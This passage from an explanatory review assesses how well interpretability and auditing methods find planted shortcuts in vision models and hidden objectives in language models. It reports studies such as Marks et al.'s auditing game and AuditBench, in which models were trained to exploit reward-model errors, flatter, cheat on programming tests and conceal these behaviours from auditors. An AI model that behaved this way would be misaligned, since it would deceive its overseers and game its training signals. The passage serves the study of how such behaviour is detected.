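| RR-ClArC | yes | penalises sensitivity to the shortcut's CAV |
| P-ClArC | yes | removes the shortcut's direction from the activations |
| Group DRO | no | trains for the group of images with the worst results |
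| DFR | no | retrains the last layer on a small balanced set |

The methods based on explanations generally did better, and CFKD was the most consistent. This indirectly supports the explanations, since correcting for the wrong concept would be unlikely to help.

Detection was the weaker step. All the methods except CFKD need group labels, which record whether each image contains the shortcut. Delzer and Bender ran these methods once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which clusters saliency maps to find the different ways a network reaches its decisions. SpRAy performed poorly on complex features and very small groups. Tuning each method was also unreliable because the validation data contained so few images without the usual correlation. Researchers who assume that group labels are available therefore leave out what may be the hardest step.

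Research on unknown shortcuts often still uses a planted one to measure performance. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, describe their work as the first, to their knowledge, that aims to uncover shortcuts without domain knowledge. This claim is doubtful, because Pahde and colleagues had already described their own framework as needing no prior knowledge. Chen, Li and Peng's method trains a sparse approximation of a vision network's computation and reads the connections between concepts from its weights. In one check, removing the ten concepts with the strongest connections for a class lowered the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used vision model, from 60% to 22%, while removing random concepts did no harm. This shows that the concepts matter to the network, but not that they are shortcuts, since removing useful concepts would also lower accuracy. Their main result,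 an 11% improvement over other methods at removing a shortcut, comes from Waterbirds, a dataset whose creators planted the shortcut by pasting birds onto backgrounds of land and water.

### Language models with hidden tendencies

Researchers have also planted biases in language models by training them to have a hidden tendency. Investigators then try to find the tendency without being told what it is. This removes one of the main advantages that testers had in earlier experiments, which was knowing what bias to look for.

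In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a hidden tendency to exploit errors in reward models, which are networks that imitate human judgements and score a chatbot's answers during training. They first trained the model on documents describing 52 fictional errors, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to avoid admitting it. The model also began to exploit the other five, along with new errors described only in a prompt. This is strong evidence that it learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly favour, rather than just 47 separate habits.

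Four teams then investigated the model. The three with access to the model and its training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder to find the revealing documents. Marks and colleagues later showed that a simpler search, based on text similarity, could have found the same solution, though they also identified other uses of sparse autoencoders that outperformed this search. A team's success with a tool on a planted test therefore doesn't show that the tool was necessary.

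Marks and colleagues acknowledge that four teams with different skills are too few to compare tools reliably. A team also can't repeat the game once it knows the answer. But Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, commented on the study's Alignment Forum post that such games are one of the best ways so far to test techniques. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a version of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could test their methods on it.

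*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which made the investigations easier to repeat. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and made four versions of each, for 56 models in total. They trained half the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on example conversations. They also trained every model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the behaviour.

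The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations with ordinary chat alone. Adding the best tool, which has a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. That tool doesn't use the network's internals, and the table shows the average effect of adding one of five tools that do, such as sparse autoencoders.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
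|---|---|---|
| Documents | weaker | +6.7 |
| Conversations | weaker | less than 1 either way |
| Documents | stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | stronger | −3.8 |

A researcher who tested only the first kind of model would have concluded that looking inside the network helps. The behaviours are the same in every row, so the difference comes from how the researchers planted and concealed them. Nobody knows which row best resembles a tendency that arises by accident, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

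One of the behaviours depends on a combination of conditions. The model gives only positive feedback if the user is a researcher at Anthropic, an AI company, and behaves normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that look inside the network helped. When another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model often wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 and 14 of 16 investigations of the two models with weaker training against confession.

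The agent also failed to use some good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. As in the human prediction studies, an accurate explanation was not always useful, so a low success rate doesn't prove that the explanation was wrong.

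Checking that the model learned the planted behaviour is as important here as it was with stickers. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all their main models showed the planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 AuditBench models, using a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, as the control. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the control. Only seven passed, so if an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, it may be because the planting failed.

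*Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures how much a tool improves another model's predictions. Its planted behaviours come from narrow additional training, and the paper notes that a tool that helps with them may not help with behaviours that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours may be easier to find because narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal representations.

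### What a failed test rules out

The case for treating planted tests as a minimum requirement depends on failure being much more informative than success. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that half of all methods are good at finding real shortcuts, and that 95% of the good methods and 60% of the bad ones pass a certain planted test. A method that passes then has a 61% chance of being good, up from 50% before the test, while a method that fails has an 11% chance.

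The evidence suggests that success on a planted bias supports only modest claims about a method. Saliency maps that could locate a tag were of little use for finding a blur, and tools that helped the agent investigate one kind of AuditBench model made it worse at investigating another. A developer whose method finds a planted sticker has shown only that the method can find conspicuous objects strongly linked to a class.

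The other half of the argument is less secure, because it assumes that nearly every good method passes. If only 70% of good methods passed in the example above, a method that failed would still have a 43% chance of being good. That could happen because some planted biases are difficult in ways that real ones aren't. A strong correlation makes a shortcut easy for the network to learn, but it leaves few exceptions for a method like SpRAy to group together. If a sticker matches the class in 99% of 1,000 photographs, there are only ten exceptions. A printed tag may also be harder for ACE to cut out than a ruler or a band-aid. In AuditBench, the researchers trained the models to conceal their behaviour, and a model with an accidental bias would not have had that training.

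A failure is most convincing when the tester can rule out such special difficulties. The tester could make the sticker larger, weaken its correlation with the class or plant it in a different network to see whether the method fails generally or only in one odd case. It is also useful to test the method on natural shortcuts that someone has confirmed by intervention. The carton watermark is a good candidate, but it would favor saliency maps because they helped to find it. It would be a fairer test of methods that had no part in its discovery.
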